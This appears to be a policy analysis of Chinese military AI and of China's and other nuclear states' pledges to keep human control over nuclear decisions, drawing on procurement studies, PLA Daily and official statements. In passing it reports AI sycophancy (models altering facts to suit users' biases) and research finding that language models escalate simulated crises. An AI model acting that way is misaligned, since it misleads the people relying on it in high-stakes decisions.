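Some sceptics doubt China's sincerity, and they often cite the PLA doctrine of legal warfare. The CMC wrote this into the PLA's political work regulations in 2003 as one of "three warfares", alongside public opinion warfare and psychological warfare. PLA writers treat law as a tool to use before, during and after a conflict, with the aim of presenting China's actions as lawful and the enemy's as unlawful. If this works, the enemy's allies hesitate to help, its public loses confidence in the war, and its commanders hold back from operations that might expose them to prosecution.

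The doctrine gives China a motive for supporting rules that would restrict other countries more than itself. If China expected to trail the United States in a class of autonomous weapon, it could campaign for a ban, condemn American deployments as illegal and keep its own programmes just outside the definition. Critics suspect something like this because China defines the autonomous weapons it calls unacceptable so narrowly.

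But the PLA's doctrine of legal warfare does not show that any particular promise is false. A government can use a legal argument against an enemy and also believe it. Accusing an enemy of unlawful conduct also works better for a state whose own conduct is lawful, so the doctrine gives the PLA a reason to train its forces to obey the law. Western governments also try to win legal arguments about their wars, which American writers call "lawfare".

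The doctrine is also a poor guide to the nuclear promise, because China and the United States made that statement together, in the same words, and it gives neither an obvious legal advantage over the other. A better test of sincerity is whether a commitment has led the PLA to give up a system, slow a programme or accept a check that it would otherwise have avoided. No such change appears in the public record, but nobody would expect one if the PLA had never wanted automated launch.

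### Doctrine is not deployment

Critics usually object that the sceptics confuse theorists' writing with policy. Military theorists in every country describe wars they would like to be able to fight, and PLA journals reward bold thinking about technology. An article about autonomous nodes is evidence that such ideas are respectable in the PLA, but not that the PLA has built the nodes or authorized them to attack.

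PLA Daily prints these visions, but it also prints articles insisting on human authority, in Chinese and for a military readership. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave the human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, a proportionally slightly smaller increase. The usual justification for human authority is that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

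Lim's keyword study of PLA Daily undercuts the suspicion that China talks about human control only to foreigners, but it is weaker evidence of what the PLA would do. Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases, and did not read every article closely. Because nothing appears in PLA Daily without official approval, Lim treats the results as evidence of the institution's commitment to a position, not of its sincerity. The position also leaves a lot of room for automation. Lim found that the newspaper accepts commanders delegating limited autonomy to machines as long as they keep the authority to intervene, and a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it would meet that standard.

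A newspaper report suggests that China has a firmer rule. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen wrote that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces, and described a "virtual commander" that researchers at the National Defence University had confined to a laboratory, where it ran simulated wars. If a written ban exists, its scope would depend on its wording. A ban on AI "leading" the armed forces would rule out an AI general, but probably not software that told a human general what to do.

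### Can the PLA build what its theorists describe?

CSET's 2024 study collected Chinese experts' own concerns about the technical obstacles to intelligentized warfare. The PLA scholar Chen Yanbiao, whose 2020 book Wortzel cites, called Chinese forces "somewhat backward" compared with American ones, especially in the integrated networks that modern command requires. Wortzel adds that political commissars share authority with unit commanders, which makes fast, decentralized decisions difficult. In an email to The Washington Times, he described the PLA's adoption of AI as "spotty".

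These assessments are dated, as AI has improved enormously since, and some of the problems have also changed. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reported that in June 2026 PLA Daily warned of the "severe threat" from AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to alter facts to suit a user's biases. The warning concerns software that officers might consult. If a commander already believed that an enemy was about to attack, a sycophantic model would confirm the belief it was meant to test.

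Better models will not necessarily solve the PLA's data problems. The PLA has not fought a war for decades, so it has little combat experience on which to train AI. PLA Daily writers quoted by Lim warn that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets, and that a system trained on a narrow set of examples may test well but perform badly in practice. Lim adds a problem that the newspaper never connects with AI. Officers who have watched Xi purge their superiors have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and AI trained on their reports will learn the exaggerations. The CMC knows that false reporting happens, since it warned against fabricated training results in disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025.

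Such obstacles are weaker grounds for optimism than they may appear. Lim points out that false reports mainly damage systems that rely on human reporting, such as tools for assessing readiness or logistics. Systems that work from sensor data, including those for targeting and tracking submarines, are much less exposed. Dishonest officers are therefore least likely to spoil the automation that most worries sceptics. Unreliability does not guarantee restraint either. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng feared a race to deploy unsafe systems.

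Xi's distrust of the officer corps could also push the PLA toward automation. Researchers at Georgetown argue that the PLA may be tempted to use AI to compensate for weak and inexperienced officers, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found PLA requests for tools to support both strategic decisions and targeting. Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with machines, but Xi has removed most of the CMC and may not feel bound by the views in its newspaper.

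### Is China unusual?

The United States also affirms human control of nuclear decisions while quickly adopting AI for conventional war. American forces used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran, according to the Bloomberg story carried by InternetUA. The Decoder reports that the Georgetown researchers see Chinese projects mirroring American ones, with each country's advances driving the other's. Much PLA thinking about AI-directed warfare is an attempt to copy the Pentagon, including the American idea of "mosaic warfare", in which AI coordinates many separate sensors and weapons. Anyone who treats a nuclear pledge combined with rapid adoption elsewhere as proof of China's bad faith would therefore have to say the same of the United States.

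That the United States has the same gap is a good answer to the charge that China is uniquely hypocritical, but it does not narrow the gap the sceptics describe. Two countries with this gap are more dangerous than one, because each has to guess how the other's machines and commanders will interact. The American rule for autonomous weapons is not strict. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every strike. Still, it is a published rule that covers conventional weapons, and critics can ask the Pentagon what "appropriate" means. The PLA has published no comparable instruction to its commanders, so foreign governments have to infer its practice from newspaper articles, textbooks and the equipment it tries to buy.

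## The case for comparing what systems do rather than what governments declare

Optimists and sceptics both base their arguments mainly on what is written in white papers, journal articles or a joint statement. Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposes comparing the systems themselves. In a February 2026 survey of China, India and the United States, Saalman examines which nuclear weapons, and which other systems that could affect nuclear forces, use AI or probably will, and for what tasks. If two countries both have software that sorts radar tracks, their officials can discuss where a person checks its output, even if they have never agreed on what "human control" means.

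### How the survey compares three countries

Saalman looks first at each country's posture (its national policies), then at norms (the rules of conduct that states share or try to promote), and finally at weapons systems. Governments publish little about AI in particular weapons, so for the weapons section Saalman relies mostly on technical papers, news stories and industry material.

The United States publishes by far the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons. Saalman calls China "a distant second", and India comes last. When India's Department of Defence Production described a wide range of military AI products in July 2022, it never used the word "nuclear". But the ranking measures only how much governments publish about AI and nuclear weapons together, and India has been fairly open about who can order a launch. In 2003 it named the only body that can authorize nuclear use,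 a political council chaired by the prime minister. Outsiders still have to piece together the Chinese equivalent from PLA textbooks.

This unevenness is Saalman's main reason for comparing functions. Comparing an American policy review with a Chinese white paper partly measures how much each government is willing to publish. Official wording also changes. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, but the Trump administration issued no review in 2025, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands. Saalman thinks China's wording became vaguer in 2025 too. The United States also speaks of "human control" for nuclear decisions but "human judgement" for conventional weapons, which leaves it unclear which term applies to an aircraft that can carry either kind. Technical and trade reports,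 by contrast, exist for all three countries.

Questions about what a system does are also harder to answer with a slogan. Every nuclear-armed government could say that it keeps humans in control, but governments might give different answers if asked whether their software removes any radar tracks before an officer sees them. They may refuse to answer such a specific question because an enemy could use the information to fool the software.

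Saalman's survey falls a little short of the comparison it recommends because it sorts each country's systems under different headings. The Chinese entries cover missile guidance, decision-making, simulation, remote sensing and swarms, while many of the American ones cover maintenance, testing and managing the warhead stockpile. For example, Saalman reports that drones inspect the surface of American B-52H bombers, and suggests that Chinese bombers may carry decision aids. Chinese bombers also need maintenance, so the contrast may reflect only what the US Air Force chooses to publicize.

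Saalman's sources also give more detail about the US missile than the Chinese ones. Saalman can use a US Air Force fact sheet to describe how the Minuteman III navigates and to judge that it does not learn as an AI system would. But Saalman can only report that China's submarine-launched missiles, the JL-2 and JL-3, do not come up in Chinese discussions of AI.

### The Chinese evidence, function by function

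Saalman writes that AI pattern recognition would help the DF-26 missile hit moving ships. This makes technical sense because a ship travelling at 30 knots covers about 14 kilometres in a quarter of an hour, so a missile fired from far away has to find it again. That gives China a reason to want AI in the DF-26, but it doesn't show that the missile has it. The reasoning also applies mainly to the missile's conventional role, since a nuclear strike on a fixed base doesn't require a search for the target.

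The evidence on hypersonic glide vehicles has the same problem. These vehicles are launched on a rocket, then separate and glide towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound, changing course on the way. Saalman expects AI to help steer them and calls the DF-27 missile, which reportedly carries one, "a prime candidate". In August 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that passed through low orbit before heading for its target. The test showed that China could fly such a vehicle, but not what kind of software steered it.

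In the survey's one example of actual AI work on glide vehicles, researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy reportedly used AI to predict a hypersonic weapon's course. Such predictions are mostly useful to a defender tracking an incoming weapon. Saalman lists this work under guidance, but it fits better under warning, where it would also matter more to a nuclear decision.

**Sensor fusion** combines readings from several sensors into one picture. By 2015 the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, had begun work on using deep learning to recognize targets and on merging data from multiple radars. Saalman writes that two bombers, the H-6N and the stealthy H-20, "may have some level of AI inclusion", such as decision aids that combine sensor data for the crew. Saalman cites a 2025 article about the H-20 on a defence news website. Such aids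 would be useful to a bomber crew, but that is not evidence that either aircraft has them.

The survey's executive summary drops the "may" and states that China "has integrated" these functions in radars, early-warning platforms and both bombers. The phrase "early-warning platforms" is especially misleading because it seems to rest on a contract for software that warns of attacks on computer networks, not of incoming missiles. The PLA's Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare, awarded the contract to the company EverSec in November 2020. Saalman took it from *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), which lists the product as a "cyber threat intelligent sensing and early warning platform". *Harnessed Lightning* compares EverSec's role to that of the American cybersecurity firms FireEye and CrowdStrike.

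Saalman's main text says clearly that the EverSec contract concerned cyber threats, but hurried readers can still get such details wrong. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* cites SIPRI's survey as documenting Chinese AI in warship management and in evaluating threat patterns, although Saalman lists both under India.

There is better evidence of AI working in real equipment for satellite image analysis. In April 2022, Asia Times reported that China had equipped its Jilin-1 commercial satellite with AI that identified small objects with 95 percent precision. If "precision" has its technical meaning, the software was right about 95 percent of the objects it flagged. Software that flagged 20 ships and was right about 19 would reach that figure even if it had missed another hundred.

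Saalman also reports that an AI-powered satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in May 2022, and that details emerged in May 2024 of a radar satellite, the Taijing-4 03, capturing images of the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. The Taijing-4 03 is reportedly one of a group of five satellites with AI processors on board. However, the survey cites the same April 2022 article for both events, and the article predates them, so it is unclear where the reports came from.

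**Wargaming.** The Chinese company DataExa offers an AI wargame called AlphaWar, inspired by AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that plays the computer game StarCraft. Saalman calls DataExa a PLA supplier, and the company names parts of the PLA as clients, but Fedasiuk and colleagues cite only an advertisement for AlphaWar. They also reproduce a picture from a war in the Taiwan Strait that the Chinese Institute of Command and Control simulated with an $80 commercial computer game.

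In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers in the PLA's Strategic Support Force had connected an experimental military AI to two commercial Chinese language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. This worries Saalman because research outside China has found that language models in simulated crises tend to escalate, sometimes as far as nuclear war. One proposed explanation is that their training data contains more about how conflicts grow than about how they calm down. That research tested models that are now years out of date, and its simulations differ greatly from real military command. It would still matter if planners learned from a wargame that attacking early usually works.

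**Swarms.** In 2020, PLA units and state-owned manufacturers bought many of the parts that a drone swarm needs, including communications equipment, software to manage the group and sensors to prevent collisions. The PLA's ground force also spent $900,000 on "drone swarm targets", possibly to practise against swarms. Saalman traces Chinese interest in swarms over more than a decade and cites a 2017 paper on hypersonic vehicles that used "pigeon-inspired optimization", a search method. The survey treats swarms as relevant to nuclear forces because swarms could watch, disrupt or attack those forces. It does not suggest that swarms would carry nuclear weapons.

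### How strong is each claim?

The table groups eight of these claims by type of evidence. The contracts come from Fedasiuk and colleagues, and the other items come from Saalman.

| Claim | Best evidence | Connection to nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| EverSec supplies AI that warns of cyber threats | Signed contract, 2020 | None shown; it could protect any network |
| The company 4Paradigm supplies decision software for battalion and company commanders | Signed contract, 2020 | None shown; the buyer was the ground force |
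| AI on the Jilin-1 satellite identifies small objects | Reported test, 2022 | Indirect; it could help find an enemy's forces |
| A military AI learns from Ernie Bot and Spark | Reported test, 2024 | None shown |
| AI predicts the course of hypersonic weapons | Reported research, 2022 | Possible use in missile warning |
| Hypersonic vehicles fly in coordinated formation | Research paper, 2017 | Possible, if they carried nuclear warheads |
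| AI helps the DF-26 hit moving ships | Inference from the missile's task | The missile can carry nuclear warheads |
| The H-20 bomber carries AI decision aids | Inference from the aircraft's likely needs | Saalman counts it among China's nuclear-related systems |

A signed contract shows that the PLA wanted a product enough to pay for it and found a seller, but not that the product arrived, worked or went into service. A reported test shows that something worked at least once, though the report usually comes from the people who built it. Research papers are weaker evidence still, since universities publish many ideas that no army ever buys, and an inference shows only that an analyst thinks AI would be useful.

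The evidence gets weaker as the systems get closer to nuclear weapons. Both contracts are for software with no known nuclear role, while the claims about the missile and the bomber are inferences. The table is consistent with China having kept AI away from its nuclear weapons, but also with China not advertising purchases of AI for them.

### What the PLA's purchases add

Procurement records are the best public evidence of what the PLA buys. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the titles of 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020 for 14 terms, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned". They removed irrelevant results by hand, such as military education contracts that contained the Chinese word for "learning". This left 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy, 1.9 percent of the total. Most were small. The average contract was worth about $240,000, and the cheapest, for an "intelligent"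 alarm, cost $1,300.

The Rocket Force awarded only four of the 343 contracts, compared with 65 for the Strategic Support Force and 58 for the ground force. Only 15 of the 343 concerned command and control, and the few described in enough detail to judge seemed designed to support human decisions, not replace them, which is mildly reassuring. But about a quarter of the procurement notices in CSET's wider collection were marked confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important AI command projects are probably among them. One would expect the most secrecy in nuclear command, so the Rocket Force's four contracts are poor evidence that it has little interest in AI.

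Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They appear to have multiplied the 1.9 percent share by an equipment budget of about $86 billion. This calculation holds only if AI's share of spending matches its share of public contracts, and one warship can cost more than thousands of small software orders. They call the figure a minimum, reasoning that the most expensive AI projects are probably secret, but it is only a rough guess.

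These contracts are now six years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The number rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The contracts were still small. The 2,090 with a stated price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

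The eightfold difference between the two studies does not show that the PLA's purchases of AI grew that much, because McFaul and colleagues covered a longer period, used language models to help sort the notices and counted a wide range of products, including virtual reality and smart manufacturing. They also studied the suppliers rather than how the PLA used the products, and found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract. State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the military still dominated the top of the list, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers with two or more contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Many of these firms advertise products for both civilian and military customers, so it is often hard to tell from a supplier's name what the PLA wanted.

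Requests for bids give more detail about uses. CSET's 2026 study of more than 9,000 of them, also from 2023 and 2024, found that the PLA asked for AI that could combine data from different sensors, recognize submarines by sound and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the projects had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and CSET cannot say which led to anything the PLA adopted.

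Several well-known accounts of Chinese military AI also draw on the same few records. Saalman takes most of the survey's Chinese contracts from Fedasiuk and colleagues, and Yuan relies partly on the same study for a list of the PLA's main AI interests. Finding the EverSec contract in two reports is therefore not evidence of two contracts.

### From a function to a rule

None of the Chinese systems in Saalman's survey or CSET's studies is known to use AI in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Nearly all are conventional or have both civilian and military uses. But Yuan points out that AI in a conventional system can affect nuclear weapons when both depend on the same command and communications equipment. Suppose one satellite network carried orders to both conventional and nuclear missile units, and AI prioritized messages when the network was overloaded. A mistake could delay a nuclear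 order or a cancellation, even though the AI played no part in deciding whether to launch.

Outsiders can also know what software does without knowing what rules its users must follow. 4Paradigm's contract was for a "decision-making model" and software for teaming humans with machines. A PLA regulation might require a battalion commander to check the evidence behind each recommendation and record a reason for accepting it, or it might let the commander approve a whole list with one click. The contract title would be the same either way. Two countries could buy identical software and place very different duties on the officers who use it. Saalman's method can therefore show where a rule on human control would have to apply, but not whether China has one.

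Detailed technical requirements could narrow this gap. If the PLA asked for targeting software that could not pass coordinates to a weapon until an officer had confirmed them, that would be good evidence of how it meant people to use the software, but not of the law behind it. CSET's collection of requests is an obvious place to look, but outsiders cannot easily search it because the originals are no longer online and CSET has withheld references to individual documents, citing their sensitivity. CSET invites readers with questions about the sources to get in touch.

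## What China's statements on human control commit it to

Outsiders cannot read the PLA's instructions to its officers, so the government's public statements are the closest thing they have to a Chinese rule on human control. China has issued such statements since 2021, but only one of the major ones, Xi's 2024 affirmation with Biden, mentions nuclear weapons. The others concern "relevant weapon systems", military AI in general, or simply AI, so outsiders have to work out which of them would apply to a nuclear launch.

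### From "relevant weapon systems" to the nuclear decision

In December 2021, China sent its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. China's disarmament ambassador called the paper the country's first proposal for regulating military AI (Xinhua, 2021). Its central demand is that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", with efforts to "ensure human suspension at any time".

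China did not specify which systems it meant. It presumably meant weapons that use AI, but it is less clear whether that includes nuclear weapons. The setting suggests that it does not. In a later working paper for the same convention, China (2025) called the convention an instrument of conventional arms control and listed the 2021 paper among its contributions there. The demand for "suspension at any time" also fits drones better than ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. However, in the 2021 paper China asked countries not to damage "global strategic balance and stability", and diplomats who use "strategic" this way usually mean nuclear forces.

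Most of the paper is advice, in which China "calls for" steps that "countries need to" take. This advice applies to China by implication, but it doesn't describe anything China has done or promises to do.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China proposed in October 2023, added little. In the passage on military AI, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using the technology. Saalman notes that neither document specified which weapons humans had to control.

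The wording first covered nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) gives the Chinese as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. This can mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the English, or that the two countries should keep to their decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The second meaning is slightly wider, because "use" could include carrying out the order as well as giving it. The English version makes the first more likely.

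The human-control sentence does not mention AI, so a simple electrical trigger that fired missiles when it detected an explosion would violate it just as much as an advanced model would. In that respect it is broader than China's other statements. But it covers only one decision, and Saalman finds that what China means by "human control" remains unclear.

### Did China back away in 2025?

A year later, the government wrote in its white paper on arms control that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Saalman sees this as a return to the general wording of 2021 and a sign that China's posture is "subject to ambiguity and change". The concern is reasonable, because the sentence on human control does not mention nuclear weapons, even though the paper has a long chapter on them and was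 an obvious place to repeat what Xi had affirmed in Lima.

But the order of events is evidence against a retreat, because China had already gone back to the general wording in April 2025, five months after Lima. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the United Nations by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asked countries to ensure that "relevant weapon systems" were under human control, without mentioning nuclear weapons. China seems to have kept both wordings, the general one for the UN and its white papers and the nuclear one for the United States. If so, the general wording in the white paper is little evidence of whether the nuclear wording still stands.

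Chinese state television still treats the Lima affirmation of human control over the use of nuclear weapons as valid. In October 2026, CCTV News listed it among the steps that China and the United States had taken together on AI. A news programme cannot restate policy on the government's behalf, but a government that wanted to drop the promise would be unlikely to want its main broadcaster to remind viewers of it.

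China's April 2025 submission also omits the demand in its 2021 paper that people be able to suspend a system at any time. That was the paper's most concrete requirement, because an inspector or a journalist could at least ask whether a weapon had an off switch. They could ask far fewer specific questions about whether a weapon is "under human control."

The 2025 wording can also be read as a wider promise that includes nuclear weapons. It adds the word "all", which was not in the 2021 sentence. The white paper covers nuclear, chemical and conventional arms, so the conventional setting of 2021 no longer limits the phrase. The aim of preventing "unauthorized actions" also resembles the assurance in the paper's nuclear chapter that China prevents unauthorized launches. In June 2026, the disarmament ambassador Shen Jian repeated that all relevant systems should remain under human control at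 all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, gave better support for this reading on 23 September 2026. He told the Security Council that in developing and using military AI, countries must ensure that humans always have the final power of decision, Xinhua reported. A nuclear launch is a military decision, so it would be hard to argue that his statement excludes it.

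The wider reading is therefore plausible, though "relevant" still lets China leave out whatever it likes. Even a promise to keep every nuclear missile under human control might not cover the computers that warn of an attack, because they are not obviously weapons. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary by a Tsinghua University working group, lists "weapon systems" separately from "other military technical equipment" that supports combat. Early-warning software would seem to belong in the second group. The glossary is unofficial, but it shows how Chinese specialists would probably understand the term.

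China's statements use different Chinese terms that are usually all translated as "human control". In the table below, English in quotation marks comes from an official version, and the rest is a literal translation. The Chinese text for April 2025 comes from *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, the original of China's UN submission.

| Occasion | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and Biden, November 2024 | 由人类控制核武器使用的决定 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
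| UN submission, April 2025 | 由人控制相关武器系统 | "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" |
| Defence ministry, March 2026 | 由人主导 | "human primacy" |
| Security Council, September 2026 | 人类始终掌握最终决策权 | humans always hold the final power of decision |
| Xi and Trump, September 2026 | 人类对人工智能技术的管控 | human management and control of AI technology |
| Xi and Trump, November 2026 | 人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | AI is always under human control |

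The loosest of these is 由人主导, "people take the lead", because a commander can lead an operation without approving each strike. Saalman noted that "human primacy" was a new term in the official English version of the white paper, and a March 2026 statement by China's defence ministry gives the English and the Chinese together. The English includes a clause that is missing from the Chinese, "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Someone reading only the English would think the spokesman had made a promise about weapons that is not in the Chinese text. The translator may just have added a standard phrase out of habit, but the difference is a good reason to check both versions before relying on either.

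### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi has discussed AI with President Trump twice in recent months. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said that humans must keep control of AI technology, according to Xinhua. The Business Times used the remark in the headline of *‘Under human control’* (2026). The Chinese account does not connect the remark to weapons. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, CCTV News reported.

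Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent also said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

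China's account is quite different. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It did not mention military decisions, and it presented the sentence as Xi's own remark, not as one of the points both sides had agreed on. Those points concerned the overall relationship, including a plan of action for what the two sides call "constructive strategic stability". Xi had already used the same words about human control in July, in a speech about AI in general at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which CCTV News covered.

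Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne quotes a joint written text on military decisions, so the claim rests on Bessent's interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

Bessent may still be right about what the two men said to each other, since Chinese state television gave some support to an earlier claim of his. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reports that in September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm Bessent's claim that the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency line for AI incidents. State television soon reported an agreed incident channel, close to what he had described. It has not reported anything similar to the November claim.

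If China confirmed Bessent's version, its commitment would extend beyond Lima to conventional war, the gap Wortzel complained about. But this version requires only that a human be "involved", which is weaker than Lima's requirement of control. An officer who switched on a targeting program in the morning and read its report at night would have been involved in everything it did. The word "major" is also vague. A nuclear launch is surely a major action, and so is an invasion, but two governments could easily disagree about whether sinking a patrol boat is.

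The two governments could also understand "super intelligence" differently. Trump signed an order on 29 September making it the US government's official term for AI, so Bessent presumably meant all AI. A Chinese official could take it to mean only systems far more capable than people, which would exclude most military software. CCTV News reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respects the American term, but in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, Trump speaks of super intelligence and Xi of artificial intelligence.

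### How far other nuclear states go

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made a more detailed promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference reviewing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). They said they would maintain "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association quotes this and the other pledges discussed below.

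"Informing" covers warning, assessment and the list of options given to a leader, and "executing" covers transmitting the order and launching the missile. The three governments therefore promised a human role at every stage from the first radar signal to the launch, while Xi and Biden promised one only in the decision itself. But each of the three governments can decide for itself which actions are "critical". A program that removes duplicate radar tracks might be classed as routine, for example, even though it could remove the track of a real missile by mistake.

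The American promise has survived the change of president, though Saalman wrote in February 2026 that this was still hard to tell. In its May 2026 report to the NPT review conference, the Trump administration said it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The new wording drops the earlier reference to actions "critical to" those decisions. That could widen the promise to cover even minor steps, or make it vaguer, because it no longer attaches to particular actions.

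France's report for the same conference referred to the 2022 commitment. The British government had separately promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" however it used AI. That promise keeps elected leaders in charge of the weapons but lets officials automate much of the work below that level.

Russia reported in 2026 that it ensures human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top leaders. This covers everything to do with nuclear weapons, but a "decisive role" is hard to measure. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This wording is broader than Lima's because it would also cover decisions to move warheads or raise the alert level. Pakistan says it supports "meaningful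 human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

The Arms Control Association's factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes no Chinese report to the 2026 conference. China does submit such reports, and the government counted six in its November 2025 white paper. The next one would be a good test of Saalman's concern, because the Lima promise would be hard to dismiss as a courtesy to Biden if China repeated it to the NPT's other members. China has also led the treaty's five nuclear powers in compiling two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, so they already have a forum where they could agree on what "human control" means.

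### A false warning

A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter. A nuclear-armed state uses AI to combine satellite and radar data. The software misclassifies a set of harmless signals as 30 incoming missiles and reports an attack with 97 percent confidence. The country's leader, who has ten minutes to decide, believes the report and orders a nuclear launch. Crews check that the order is genuine and fire.

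How the software's alert reaches the leader matters. It could go straight to the leader's screen, or it could go first to a duty officer who has two minutes to review it, sees only the software's conclusion and passes it on.

| Pledge | Nobody checks the alert | An officer approves it |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Broken: no human controlled a step critical to informing the decision | Arguable: the officer was involved but had little real control |
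| United States, 2026 | Broken: no human in the loop for informing the decision | Kept, at least on paper |
| United Kingdom, June 2022 | Kept: a political leader gave the order | Kept |
| Russia, 2026 | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| India, 2026 | Kept | Kept |
| Xi and Biden, 2024 | Kept: a human decided | Kept |
| China's white paper, 2025 | Kept, unless warning software is a "relevant weapons system" | Kept |
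| China's no-first-use pledge | Broken | Broken |

Xi and Biden promised in Lima that a person would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they made no promise about how well informed that person would be. A critic could reply that a leader who acts on a false picture does not meaningfully control the decision. That is a persuasive account of what goes wrong in such a case, but a poor reading of the Lima text, because by the same reasoning a leader deceived by a human spy would also have lost control.

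If the software had also put missile crews on higher alert by itself, India's pledge would apply but the Lima text would not, because the software would have made a decision regarding nuclear weapons, though not the decision to use them.

As the last row of the table shows, a launch on a false alarm would plainly break China's no-first-use pledge, which makes no exception for an honest mistake. That pledge dates from 1964 and has nothing to do with AI. India would break its own no-first-use pledge in the same way.

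Of China's statements, the defence ministry's from March 2026 comes closest to covering a false warning. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, objected to allowing AI to "excessively affect war decisions". A warning system that frightens a leader into launching would be a clear example. But Jiang was criticizing the United States for its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, and did not offer this as a limit on the PLA. If Chinese officials applied the same standard to themselves, their position would come close to the American and European promise about "informing" a decision.

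Something similar has reportedly happened on a smaller scale. CCTV News retold a CNN report from September 2026 that an intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, so American forces thought the ship was carrying nuclear material and prepared to board it. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that AI had helped write it. The analyst had passed on the error even though people were involved throughout. The officer caught it, apparently because there was time to ask where the report came from.

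### When a declaration becomes law

None of these pledges is a treaty, but a government can sometimes bind itself in law by making a public statement. The leading authority is the two judgments in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. During 1974, the French president and several ministers publicly announced that France would end atmospheric testing after that year's series. The court ruled in December 1974 that these announcements had bound France, and it closed the cases because the two countries had obtained what they wanted.

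The court held that a public statement binds a state if the state intended it to. The statement can be spoken or written, and other countries need not accept it or give anything in return. Judges look for the intention in the words and the circumstances, and they narrowly interpret any statement that limits a state's freedom of action. In its 2006 guiding principles, the UN's International Law Commission added that the terms must be clear and specific. It also confirmed that heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have the authority to make such declarations.

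China's general statements on military AI easily fail this test. In the 2021 paper and the April 2025 submission, China made recommendations for all countries. The white paper's "it is essential to ensure" is also a recommendation, and because the paper doesn't define "relevant", nobody could identify the weapons it covers. Bessent's interview cannot bind China either, because a minister in one government cannot make promises for another.

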